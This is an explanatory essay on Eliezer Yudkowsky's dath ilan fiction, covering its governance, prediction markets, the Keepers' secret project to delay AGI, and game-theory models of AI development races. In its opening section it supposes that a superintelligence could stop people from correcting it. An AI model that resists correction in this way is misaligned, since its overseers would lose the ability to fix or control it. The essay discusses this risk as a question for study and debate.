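# Dath ilan and fiction about a civilization competent enough to handle AGI

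## What dath ilan is and where it appears

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth that Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about since 2014. Its people cooperate far better than people on the real Earth, but its technology is about equal or slightly behind. One government runs the whole planet. A few generations before the main stories begin, its leaders recognized artificial general intelligence as a danger and chose to delay it.

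Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and started LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. He has argued for about twenty years that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone unless their makers first solve hard technical problems. He also writes fiction, most famously *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel of about 660,000 words.

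The stories take a few ideas for granted. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, or what is good, as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky fears that if somebody builds a superintelligence before anybody has solved alignment, people may not get a second try, because the machine could prevent them from correcting it.

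Dath ilan relies on prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events, for almost everything. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a bridge opens by June and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 80 percent can expect to profit by buying tickets at 60 cents, and that buying pushes the price up. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as a probability estimate from people with money at stake. A government can also open markets on what would happen under each of two policies, compare the prices, and refund the bets on the policy it rejects. Dath ilan's government states the outcome it wants and consults markets of roughly this kind on how to achieve it.

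Yudkowsky imagined dath ilan as a planet where he would be the median person. Half the population is cleverer and steadier than he is, half is less so, and people of that sort designed the schools, laws and streets for one another. One reader now asks new acquaintances what a planet with them as the median person would be like, to learn what they value. Other readers find the premise flattering to Yudkowsky.

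### From an April Fools' joke to glowfic

For April Fools' Day 2014, Yudkowsky posted "My April Fools Day Confession" on his Tumblr blog. He claimed to be an unremarkable man from another world, dath ilan, who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body with Yudkowsky's memories added to his own. According to LessWrong's *Dath Ilan*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky co-edits, he had supposedly plagiarized all his ideas from dath ilan, where standard schooling includes training in rationality. Functional decision theory, an account of rational choice that Yudkowsky helped to develop on Earth, is just called decision theory in dath ilan.

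The joke was partly serious from the start. Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* (2022) collects passages relevant to AI, including the part of the confession where the narrator remembers that nobody at home ever talked about threats to human survival. In retrospect, he suspects the silence was deliberate. He decides that if his arrival on Earth has any purpose, it must be to deal with AI, which is why he has not tried to import the rest of dath ilan's way of life.

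On 1 April 2021 Yudkowsky went back into character, this time on Facebook, and invited questions. Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, republished the exchange there with Yudkowsky's permission as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" ("ask me anything"). Some readers were frustrated that the answers often described results without explaining how dath ilan achieved them. When asked how dath ilan had solved some problem, Yudkowsky often replied that people there were good at economics or coordination, so the problem had never come up. In another answer, he explained that dath ilani authors try not to offer readers fantasy worlds more attractive than reality, so a respectable fantasy novel gives its hero a disadvantage and some awful place to reform. Within months he was writing a story of that kind.

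Yudkowsky wrote it as glowfic, a form of collaborative online fiction in which authors take turns posting as their characters in a thread, as on a forum. Posts range from a few lines to a few pages. Each post carries the character's name and a small portrait, which the author changes to suit the character's mood, and occasionally a post has a portrait but no text. Most glowfic writers use pseudonyms. Yudkowsky's is Iarwain, and his main co-authors on dath ilan have been Alicorn, Lintamande and Swimmer963.

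A commenter under Yudkowsky's *ProjectLawful.com* (2022), the LessWrong post that announced the longest of these stories, pointed out that players writing in this form do not know where a story is going and cannot revise what they have already posted, so a scene worth a paragraph can run for pages. The form also affects the worldbuilding. Another commenter there said Yudkowsky filled in details of dath ilan whenever the plot needed them, sometimes after asking for suggestions on Twitter. No one planned the setting in full beforehand, and some figures differ slightly between texts.

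The main texts, in order, are these:

| Text | Date | Yudkowsky's co-author | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My April Fools Day Confession" | 2014 | none | An average dath ilani wakes up as Yudkowsky |
| "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" | 2021 | none (readers ask questions) | The same narrator answers questions about home |
| "a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court" | 2021 | Alicorn | Thellim, a matchmaker, arrives in Velgarth, the world of Mercedes Lackey's Valdemar novels |
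| "but hurting people is wrong" | 2021 | Alicorn | Thellim arrives instead in Eclipse, a setting original to glowfic |
| "mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus" | from 2021 | Lintamande | Keltham arrives in Cheliax, a country in league with Hell; first book of *Project Lawful* |
| "a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court" | under way by April 2022 | Swimmer963 | Merrin, an emergency medic, arrives in Cheliax |

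In almost all of the glowfic, an ordinary citizen of dath ilan lands somewhere worse, and readers learn about dath ilan from the contrast. They learn how it teaches people to think mostly by watching a character do it. In Velgarth, for instance, Thellim meets people who use Mindspeech to send thoughts straight into one another's heads. Her hosts treat it as a simple gift. Thellim reasons that it can't be simple, because two brains store the idea of a tree in different networks and possibly in different formats, so something must be doing an enormous amount of translation. At the same time, she warns herself that she is speculating far beyond her data.

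Swimmer963 is the sole author of "to face the death you're never that far from", which follows Merrin through more than a week of intensive care inside dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki has a warning that the story's dath ilan is "dubiously canonical". A shorter piece, "Lies Told To Children", also belongs to the setting; LessWrong lists it apart from the others because of spoilers.

### *Project Lawful*

"mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus" opens the much longer *Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*. When Yudkowsky announced the work on LessWrong in 2022, it had passed 1,000,000 words and was still being written. He writes Keltham and everything to do with dath ilan. Lintamande writes most of the other characters and their world, and other authors write smaller parts.

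The pace is slow even for a book of that size. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* includes a table of contents, made by fans for a read-along podcast, that gives each chapter's word count. Its first three "books" total about 91,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel, and take Keltham from the plane crash to lunch the next day.

Keltham is a teenager, and more selfish than his neighbours. He wants to get rich as an investor, marry about two dozen women and father 144 children. His motive for having so many children is philosophical, according to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan-written guide to the story's plot devices. Dath ilan subsidizes the children of people whose traits the public wants more of. Keltham expects no subsidy and means to prove that Civilization has undervalued people like him, but then his plane crashes.

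Keltham wakes in Golarion, the world of the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder. Magic works there, gods intervene in politics, and the dead go to afterlives that everyone knows are real. He lands among the forces of Cheliax, a country that worships Asmodeus and where most people go to Hell when they die. The first person he talks to is Carissa Sevar, a wizard in the Chelish army who hopes to go to Hell and become a devil. Keltham sees a vast opportunity in the country's poverty and sets out to give Cheliax an industrial and scientific revolution, at a profit. He has the usual dath ilani schooling in mathematics and economics, and he has read a lot of dath ilani fiction about people in his position, which includes details such as the steps for making sulfuric acid from raw materials.

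The Chelish government wants to use Keltham's knowledge to conquer the world, so its agents build an elaborate deception to keep him from learning what Hell is and what "Evil" means in Golarion. Most of the story's tension comes from readers knowing the truth almost at once, while Keltham does not uncover it until the end of the sixth thread. He then decides that he would rather destroy all of creation than let Hell continue. He makes himself a god, builds weapons that could do this, and negotiates with the other gods until they agree to shut Hell down.

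Between these events, Keltham lectures on probability, bargaining, and how his home governs itself. The story never spends long in dath ilan, but his lectures and memories make *Project Lawful* the fullest account of it. They explain much of how dath ilan works that the Facebook answers left out.

### The society

Baseline, dath ilan's common language, marks the names of persons and other agents. Its speakers leave that marker off the name of their world because they have decided that they do not want to become a hive mind. English versions show the missing marker with lower-case letters. The people do call their society Civilization and their government Governance.

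About one billion people live in dath ilan. According to LessWrong, they were clever and cooperative enough to reach modern technology before growing as numerous as the people of Earth. Their average IQ is 143 on Earth's scale, where the average is 100 and only about one person in 500 scores that high. Their average is the result of "heritage optimization", in which the government has used subsidies for an unknown number of generations to influence who has more children. Civilization tells people at the age of 20 what it would pay toward their children, based on targets that the public has voted on. In *Project Lawful*, Keltham guesses that he would not receive an offer, but the narrator reveals that he would have, because his unusual happiness and drive would have outweighed his selfishness.

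This already departs from the 2014 premise. A world in which Yudkowsky is average could in principle result from luck or upbringing, but in the later texts the cause is a government-funded breeding policy.

Keltham's lecture on Governance describes the political system in detail. Its premise is that voters need to know the person who holds their vote and be able to talk to them. Anyone who is at least thirteen, or who has passed a competence test, gives their vote to a Delegate. A Delegate needs at least 50 votes to count and gains less and less from each vote beyond 200. Delegates choose full-time Electors, who each represent 4,000 to 25,000 voters. Electors choose Representatives, and the nine candidates with the most support among the Representatives become the Nine Legislators of Civilization. Voters can drop a Delegate immediately but must wait 60 days to add a new one, so they can withdraw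 trust quickly but a charismatic newcomer can't take over the government overnight. Former Delegates can never become Electors, and former Electors can never become Representatives, because the designers did not want politicians who owed their promotion to the tier above them.

The Legislators pass worldwide regulations and appoint the Chief Executive and the highest judges. Each regulation lapses unless a serving Legislator has read it aloud and taken personal responsibility for it. Once a year, the whole population rehearses a revolution in the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival.

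The number of Representatives differs between texts. In a passage that Kwa quotes, set a few generations before Thellim's time, the Nine Legislators summon an assembly of 324. In Keltham's lecture there are roughly a thousand, each standing for between 300,000 and 3,000,000 votes. Both counts are workable for a population of a billion, since each Representative would stand for about three million people in the first case and one million in the second. The assembly may have grown in the meantime, or Yudkowsky may not have checked that the numbers matched.

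Governance raises most of its revenue by taxing land value. It also taxes marketing and goods that people buy for status, but not income. A land value tax is based on the value of the ground alone, excluding anything the owner has built or planted there. The case for it appears in another of Keltham's memories, from early childhood. His teachers told him that property is a system of imaginary tags that everyone agrees to respect. If one woman, Elzbeth, came to own all the land in the world through a series of fair trades, children born afterwards would have no reason to keep respecting the tags, because the arrangement would offer them nothing. So people in dath ilan in effect rent land from everyone, and each newborn acquires a share in the proceeds. Keltham at once demanded his share in cash, and an adult explained that it was being spent on public services and gave him illustrated accounts.

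Some of that money pays for Quiet Cities, which also appear in "but hurting people is wrong". They are for the roughly 5 percent of people who cannot be happy in Civilization as it is. Governance regards these people as injured by the majority's choices and treats the cities as a kind of insurance that everyone holds from birth.

More of it pays for freezing the dead. Dath ilan cryopreserves everyone, including chimpanzees. Medics cool the body, or at least the head, soon after death and store it in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Only about a hundred people a year die beyond saving, or "for real", as a character in one of Kwa's extracts puts it. The character also says that prediction markets give the frozen a 97 percent chance of being revived, and calls that figure absurdly high for any claim about the distant future. Many of the stranger customs follow from this practice.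 A murderer who doesn't want the victim to be lost for good can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, a government service whose staff collect the head for freezing and have sworn not to report the crime. Flying is one of the few activities that Governance regulates strictly, because a crash can destroy brains beyond preserving, including those of people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Yudkowsky has Keltham die in a plane crash, the sort of death that dath ilani fear most.

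The Keepers, a group with far more rigorous training in reasoning, hold dangerous knowledge and act as a counterweight to Governance, the elected government. Dath ilan's counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, took her idea to the Keepers before she told Governance.

The idea of the Keepers developed gradually. In the 2014 confession, the people who decide what the public should hear about are the "serious people" and the "shadarak", a word from the narrator's own language. In the later Facebook session, they are the "Senior Very Serious People". In the glowfic, they are the Keepers, an order with oaths and a formal place in the constitution.

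A larger change from the original confession is that, in the glowfic, dath ilan has hidden its history from its present population, shutting away the old books and mothballing the old cities. According to LessWrong, the effect on the storytelling is that characters who land in a badly run society have never read about one and have to work out from scratch what they are seeing.

The characters who describe dath ilan to the reader know too little to explain it fully. Thellim arranges marriages, Merrin treats emergencies, and Keltham had not yet made his first fortune. They know how the elections work and what the land tax pays for, but none of them has been told about AGI, so only a narrator who knows more than they do can describe what the Keepers and the Nine Legislators decided about it.

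## How dath ilan responds to the discovery of AGI

Yudkowsky uses such a narrator in one short passage of the glowfic, set "a few generations" before Thellim's time. The passage is probably from "but hurting people is wrong". According to Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias*, a guide to worlds that glowfic authors have modelled on themselves, that story is the only early thread with scenes set on dath ilan, and some of its details may no longer hold.

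### The emergency assembly

The highest of the Keepers calls the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting. Shortly afterwards, she and the Nine summon the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency assembly. The Nine stand beside her while she speaks, to show the Representatives that the legislators they chose support her. She tells them that the universe is colder and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

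She asks for controls, slowdowns and halts on several major technologies. To enforce them, she wants electronic surveillance far more pervasive than anybody has ever considered allowing. She also wants roughly a fifth of the world's smart people to work on a new secret project under maximum security, while appearing in public to have burned out or retired.

The last request covers "present and future" smart people, so she expects the work to outlast everyone in the room. The size of the project depends on who counts as smart, which Yudkowsky leaves open. In a population of one billion, a fifth of the smartest 0.1 percent would be 200,000 people, and a fifth of the smartest 10 percent would be 20 million. Kwa summarizes the request as 20 percent of researchers, which suggests a number closer to the lower figure. Even then, medicine, engineering and every other field would lose a fifth of their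 best people, and nobody could tell their remaining colleagues why.

The Keeper doesn't explain any of this to the Representatives. She could in principle, but that would add a noticeable risk while Civilization still has no mechanisms to stop the information from spreading. The risk grows quickly with the size of the audience. If each person who learns a secret has a 1 percent chance of letting it slip, the chance of at least one leak is about 9 percent among nine people and about 96 percent among 324. If the Representatives were ten times as discreet, it would still be about 28 percent.

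The Representatives have to approve the surveillance on trust, because no one can safely tell them what it is for until it exists. They can't check the argument, so they have to judge the people making it, and they know that the highest Keeper and all nine Legislators agree.

Then the Keeper kills herself by destroying her brain, so nobody can freeze and revive her. The Representatives have to decide how to interpret her death.

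Yudkowsky's narrator explains why the Representatives ought to ignore the leader's act. If a leader could win a vote by destroying herself, the system would favour leaders willing to do that, which would be a terrible way to choose them. Sensible people would therefore give such an act no weight, and a sensible leader would foresee this and not try it. Yet the Representatives then adopt her plan.

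One reader complained that this contradicts the decision theory dath ilan teaches every child. Under that theory, people choose a policy partly for how others will behave if they expect it. For example, a government might refuse all ransoms so that kidnappers have nothing to gain. By approving the plan, the Representatives seem to reward behavior they should discourage. Another reader noted the narrator's remark in the scene that assent would set bad incentives in "the world that was most probably the case". This leaves room for an improbable world where the danger outweighs the bad incentives.

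The second reader's interpretation makes sense as an account of what the Representatives might come to believe. Suppose one of them initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the danger is that bad, and that a Keeper would be a thousand times more likely to destroy her own brain if it were than if it weren't. After the suicide, her estimate should be about 50 percent. Keepers have such a reputation for sanity that a factor of a thousand isn't absurd. But the incentive problem remains, because the next Keeper with an unpopular proposal knows that suicide has worked once.

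### What the earlier versions leave to inference

The narrator of the 2014 confession recalls that nobody in dath ilan talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, and he infers from this silence that there was a plan. He is sure that the "serious people" had enough imagination to think of all three, so he concludes that they had decided public discussion would not help.

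He also has evidence from computing, where dath ilan's technology stalled about ten years before he left. After seeing Earth's computers, he is reasonably certain that his own people could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise. Without that comparison, he could easily have taken the stall to mean that better chips are hard to make.

At the same time, dath ilan gave a surprising amount of publicity to abstract questions about agents that can modify themselves, including questions about reflective consistency. A method of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would choose to keep it when free to rewrite itself. The narrator suspects that dath ilan's AI developers were relying on this theory and wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes in it, so they published the mathematics while keeping its application secret.

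In the 2021 Facebook session, reader Emielle Potgieter asked what dath ilan's biggest problem was. Yudkowsky, in character, said he assumed that the Senior Very Serious People saw AGI as a big one. He again cited the silence and the slow progress in computing as reasons. He also cited his own education, because he found that he could make many correct inferences about AGI as soon as somebody on Earth mentioned it.

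The lessons that prepared him were officially about hypothetical aliens and economies that go wrong. They included a lot about orthogonality, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. They also included a lot about Goodhart's Curse, which says that a powerful optimizer, given an imperfect measure of what people want, tends to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get teachers who drill the test, and a far more capable optimizer would find stranger and worse ways to raise the scores. A student could learn all of this from examples about aliens and schools without ever hearing that someone might build such an optimizer.

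According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky changed some of the backstory between the confession and the Facebook session. But the two narrators reason about AGI in much the same way. Both are guessing, and neither has met anyone who would confirm the guess. The assembly scene shows readers the order itself, with a date and a number of people.

The dates don't match exactly. If Civilization imposed its controls a few generations ago, they can't have started with a stall that began only ten years before the first narrator's departure. Perhaps the Keepers allowed slow progress for decades and then called a halt, since the Keeper asks for both slowdowns and halts. But it is at least as likely that Yudkowsky had no assembly in mind when he wrote the line about chips in 2014.

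None of the three versions ties the controls to AI alone. The 2014 narrator lists three forbidden subjects, and the Keeper asks for limits on several technologies. One reader doubted that leaders at such an early stage could have singled out AGI from other dangers that deserved equal attention. If they could not, they would have had to slow research in many fields, which is consistent with the speech.

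In *Project Lawful*, Keltham also has to guess, and his first guess is wrong. After meeting real gods, he wonders whether dath ilan once had gods too, and whether the Great Screen, which conceals his world's history, exists to stop people from learning enough to pray to them. Otherwise, he can't explain why he knows no standard speculations about "hypothetical superagents", a subject that many people at home could have thought of and would have found interesting.

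### Bets without reasons

Keltham also finds it odd that the Keepers occasionally bet heavily against a proposal in the prediction markets without explaining why. He has seen this in markets he followed himself. His example is a plan to push harder on teaching "computer-science" to average children, once the children of his generation turn out slightly smarter than their parents.

The Keepers warn only that people will later vote that this plan was a bad idea. A market can easily convey this kind of warning. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if Civilization adopts the plan and voters later judge it a mistake. Ordinary traders see little wrong with computer lessons, so the ticket sells for 10 cents. The Keepers then buy tickets until the price reaches 80 cents. Everyone can now see that the best-informed traders expect people to regret the plan, and Governance drops it even though nobody outside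 the order knows why people would regret it.

Keltham supposes that the subject damages some people's thinking, and that the Keepers would rather not describe the damage in case the description does harm too. He doesn't think it looks like part of a plot to rule the world. Readers who know about the secret project will suspect a simpler motive, since more good programmers would mean more people who could rediscover AGI. Yudkowsky doesn't confirm this in the lecture, but it fits the stalled chips and the missing speculations.

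Some readers thought these bets would give the secret away, because a careful observer could list the topics the Keepers bet against and look for what the topics have in common. Keltham has evidently seen the problem, since he remarks that compiling such a list in public wouldn't be helpful. Other readers replied that the Keepers have little choice. They keep the secret to stop people from building AGI, so it would make no sense to let computing advance quickly just to hide their opinion of it. On this view, the Keepers spend generations earning a reputation for honesty so that they can occasionally tell people not to do something without giving a reason.

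The second group has the better argument about the Keepers' motives, but these bets have another weakness. If dath ilan refunds bets on rejected policies here, a warning that persuades Governance is never scored. Governance drops the lessons, the traders get their money back, and nobody finds out whether voters would have regretted the lessons. The Keepers' track record can therefore come only from their other bets. Keltham raises a similar worry when he says that what the Keepers bid against "largely doesn't get done", and that corrupted Keepers could be steering Civilization this way.

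### The 97 percent market

In the story, 97 percent is the market price of the bet on reviving frozen people, though fans of dath ilan often cite it as the civilization's chance of solving alignment.

The dath ilani who quotes the 97 percent figure specifies that it is the chance that the frozen actually return. That requires the technology to work, revival to be possible in principle, Civilization to last long enough, and the bodies to stay safe until then. If these four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.2 percent. In effect, the Keepers are claiming that they could make thirty such statements and be wrong about once.

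The speaker trusts such a bold number because the Keepers may trade in this market. If they used their secret knowledge for anything, they would use it to protect the frozen, so the price may reflect abilities that nobody else has heard of.

Kwa infers from this that dath ilan has a better than 97 percent chance of solving alignment. The inference needs a premise that the speaker never states: nobody will revive the frozen unless somebody first solves alignment. The premise is defensible because repairing a frozen brain is so difficult that it probably takes a superintelligence, and an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the frozen. If so, someone has solved alignment in every future where the frozen wake up, and the chance of solving alignment is at least as high as the chance of revival.

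Several readers rejected the premise. A cautious civilization might never solve alignment, never build AGI, and still learn to revive people after some centuries of ordinary biology. In that case the price says much less about alignment. The general relation is:

P(revival) = P(revival if solved) × P(solved) + P(revival if not solved) × P(not solved)

If revival is impossible without a solution to alignment, the last term is zero and the chance of a solution must be at least 97 percent. If revival is instead certain with a solution and 95 percent likely without one, the same price implies only a 40 percent chance of solving alignment. If patient biologists have a 97 percent chance of achieving revival by themselves, the price is compatible with no chance of a solution.

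One reply was that nobody could be 97 percent sure of rebuilding something as complex as a brain without strong AI to help. But that argument also casts doubt on the 97 percent price itself. Another reader pointed out that dath ilan has apparently never revived anyone, and that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might find that the freezing had destroyed what mattered. Defenders of the price answer that the story assumes dath ilan's scientists know the freezing preserves the necessary structure, which leaves the very hard problem of reading and repairing it.

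Kwa wrote to Yudkowsky to ask, and reports that he confirmed the interpretation that dath ilan would really solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds. In the later discussion, Kwa said less firmly that Yudkowsky "seems to agree". Either way, this is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believes about dath ilan, but a reader still could not reach that conclusion from the market price alone.

Most people who could trade in the market have never heard of AGI, so they are missing the most important fact about the future they are betting on. One reader said this made it less a market than a press statement from the Keepers. Kwa guesses that ordinary traders stay out because they know the Keepers have better information. In that case the price would be reliable if the Keepers are, but it would no longer combine the knowledge of many independent people, which is the usual reason for trusting a market.

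A society that knew about AGI could bet on the danger directly. One reader described a bet in which Bob pays Alice $50,000 today, and Alice pays Bob $200,000 in five years if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, Alice should accept if she puts the chance of survival below 25 percent, and Bob should accept if he puts it higher. Alice is paid first because she couldn't collect after the end of the world. Dath ilan can't open such a market to the public without telling everyone what might end the world. The price on the frozen is the nearest thing its citizens have to a forecast about AGI, though they don't know that AGI affects that price.

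Readers also argued about whether 3 percent leaves enough room for everything else that could go wrong. One cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of natural risks, about one in a thousand per millennium for supervolcanoes and one in 100,000 for asteroids and comets, which would use up very little of the 3 percent. Another worried more about the number of possible disasters than about any single one. A thousand separate threats, each with a 0.003 percent chance, would use up the whole margin. One such threat might be a political movement that decides to punish criminals by destroying their frozen bodies. The stories don't settle this, since Yudkowsky chose the number himself, based on how much he thinks a well-run civilization could achieve with enough time.

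### Waiting for a solution

Readers who know the glowfic well describe dath ilan's response as a single project to solve alignment and to hold computing back until someone does. It would make little sense as a permanent ban on AGI. To enforce a ban, the Keepers would need inspectors and perhaps some researchers to help them recognize forbidden work, but not a fifth of the smart people in every future generation.

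Because the Keepers can slow hardware development, dath ilan's researchers are not in a race and can take as long as the project needs. If rival companies or countries were building AGI, safety researchers would have to finish before the fastest of them did. By the time of the main stories, the project has been running for generations.

Dath ilan also has less reason to hurry than Earth does. On Earth, nearly everyone who dies before the research is finished is gone for good, so people who expect powerful AI to cure disease and ageing have a strong reason to want it soon. If dath ilan's frozen dead really can be revived, a century of delay would mean only around 10,000 permanent deaths there.

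The frozen also give Civilization a reason not to wait forever. It has promised them a future "when Civilization becomes that powerful", and every generation adds more people who rely on that promise. If Yudkowsky is right that the promise depends on alignment, a permanent ban would leave them all frozen.

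## Civilizational adequacy and what would have to differ

Dath ilan can spend generations on alignment because nobody there is racing to build AGI first. Yudkowsky usually attributes Earth's different situation to civilizational inadequacy, a society's failure to take available steps that would prevent great harm, because of how its incentives and institutions work. He developed the idea in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), whose examples come mostly from medicine, science and central banking.

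### What adequacy means

Yudkowsky starts with efficient prices. A price is efficient relative to a trader if that trader can't predict its average movement. The price may still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as the trader couldn't have known in which direction.

A market can be inefficient and still inexploitable, meaning that no participant can find a way to get knowably more of some resource, such as money, than the others. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand optimists bid up the prices, while 10,000 fund managers see that the local oil business may collapse and that houses are overpriced. The managers can't profit from this knowledge because they have no way to borrow a house, sell it now and buy it back for less later.

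Adequacy relates two resources, such as dollars and lives. A medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that rate. Yudkowsky is most interested in inadequate systems where many of the people involved would like to take a remaining opportunity but something about the system blocks them.

Inadequate systems also tend to be inexploitable, which helps explain why they last. Scientists in a field that neglects a cheap cure are already competing as hard as they can for publications and grants, and a newcomer with the cure has to outcompete them for both. An altruistic researcher can still work on the cure if the only obstacle is that it earns few citations, but won't find the money if it also brings funders no prestige.

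### Babies fed on soybean oil

The book's main example is the treatment of babies who can't digest food and need intravenous feeding. From 1961 the standard mixture took all its fat from soybean oil, which contains different fats from breast milk, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In one trial of babies who already had this damage, 3 of the 42 who received fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant. Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed transplants. In 2012 only one American hospital could provide the better mixture, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

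Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had told the same story, later checked it against a speech by the pharmacist who did most to get the fish-oil product approved. In *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, he concludes that his version was basically true but got some details wrong.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the people who make a decision gain little from making it well. A large trial would have settled the question about soybean oil, but journals and universities give most of the credit to whoever discovers an effect, so few researchers want to spend years confirming one.

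In other cases, the people who decide can't get reliable information from the people who have it. Parents would have been furious about the soybean oil if they had understood the problem. But the public hears so many alarms that it can't tell which ones to believe, much as a used-car buyer can't take a seller's word that a car is sound.

The remaining group, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is making their best choice given what everyone else is doing. A doctor who gave a baby an unapproved mixture could lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on could be sued. Neither could fix the system alone, even if everyone in it preferred a different one.

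Some equilibria survive only because of what people believe about other people's beliefs. In *Moloch’s Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky imagines that investors widely believe the best company founders have red hair. An early investor who finds this silly will still avoid a blond founder, because the company will go bust if the next round of investors turns it down. Those investors may also find it silly, but they worry about the round after theirs. Yudkowsky also writes that he often heard from AI researchers who worried about AGI but didn't dare to say so publicly. Dath ilan is just as quiet about AGI, but because its leaders decided that it should be.

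### Two developers in a race

A race to build AI can be a trap of the same kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, or equally two companies, that can each race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0. If the winner loses control of its machine, both sides suffer a harm of size C. The chance of losing control is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

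Two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one of them races, its chance rises to about 82 percent. With C set to 1, the lone racer can therefore expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The same formulas give the other payoffs for developer A, and developer B's are the mirror image:

| | C = 1, B pauses | C = 1, B races | C = 5, B pauses | C = 5, B races |
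|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **A races** | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When C is 1, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 0.28, although both could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race.

When C is 5, A should race if B races but pause if B pauses. It is therefore stable for both to race or for both to pause, and both developers greatly prefer that both pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. The game has this form when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that range, A should pause even if B races.

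Writers who disagree about which game describes the real race mostly disagree about what the players care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out the danger of losing control, so a country that pauses alone always ends up less secure, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race is a stag hunt, because a machine powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage could also provoke its rivals to attack, or do enormous damage if it escaped control. That is a good reason to think C is high. But governments act on the danger they perceive, so a government that fears its rival more than its own machine is still in the left half of the table.

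### Beliefs, inspections and similar minds

Persuading only one developer of the danger may achieve nothing. Suppose A believes that C is 5 and B believes that it is 1. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too, because its payoff from racing (−0.33) is better than its payoff from holding back (−0.43), even though A expects the race to end badly.

If both are persuaded, each still has to believe that the other is likely enough to hold back. With C at 5, A should pause if it sees more than about a 20 percent chance that B will, but with C at 2 the chance has to be about 79 percent. Katzke and Futerman note more generally that the worse a race would be, the less trust the players need. They also suggest that it could be enough for both sides to show that they are reliably rational. This seems too optimistic, because racing is rational for a player who expects the other to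 race. The two sides also need a way to know which equilibrium they are heading for, such as a public agreement.

Inspections can provide some of this confidence, and they can also help in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C is 1 and B promises to pause unless it catches A racing. If B catches A early enough to catch up fully, A gets 0.28 instead of 0.57. A can then expect to do worse by racing than by pausing if the chance of being caught this early is above roughly 24 percent.

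Late in a race, however, the same inspections could make things worse. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that learns its rival has nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. The paper recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes stable at a C of about 0.3 instead of 1.6 if the loser of a safe race gets half the value of winning.

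Dath ilan's schools teach another way to avoid a race, functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the result of a way of reasoning that other agents may share. If A and B reason in the same way, they will make the same choice, so A only has to compare mutual restraint with mutual racing. Mutual restraint is better, at 0.50 against 0.28, even in the prisoner's dilemma. With C at 1, pausing is still better if B is more than about 70 percent likely to choose as A does.

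The standard objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A gains by racing whatever B has decided. Defenders answer that agents who accept this objection predictably end up with 0.28 each, while agents who reject it and can recognize one another get 0.50. Even if the defenders are right, their argument is of little use to two developers with different beliefs, staff and pressures, because neither has much reason to think the other reasons the same way, and either could gain by pretending to.

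### Smarter people in the same traps

Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2021 question-and-answer session doubted that making everyone as clever as he is would remove traps of this kind, because people with the same incentives would just get better at their old jobs. One reader's example was the FDA, the American drug regulator, whose staff must ensure that every approved drug is safe and effective, which is not the same as helping patients live longer. Smarter staff would catch more errors, but smarter company scientists would make fewer obvious errors and hide bad results better, because their employer may go bankrupt if the drug fails. Everyone would work harder and the patients would be no better off. Someone also suggested that society on Earth partly depends on human weakness, since tired regulators let people do things and police officers forget some of the laws.

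The payoff table supports this objection. The players need only enough intelligence to see that 0.57 is more than 0.50, and making them cleverer doesn't change either number.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after the demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, describes competitions in which people can get ahead by giving up something else they value. The rest have to copy them or fail, and eventually everyone is back in the same relative position, but without the thing they gave up. In one of his examples, rats fill an island until food runs short, and the rats that stop making art to look for food outbreed those that continue. Cleverness could make this worse by helping people find new things to sacrifice.

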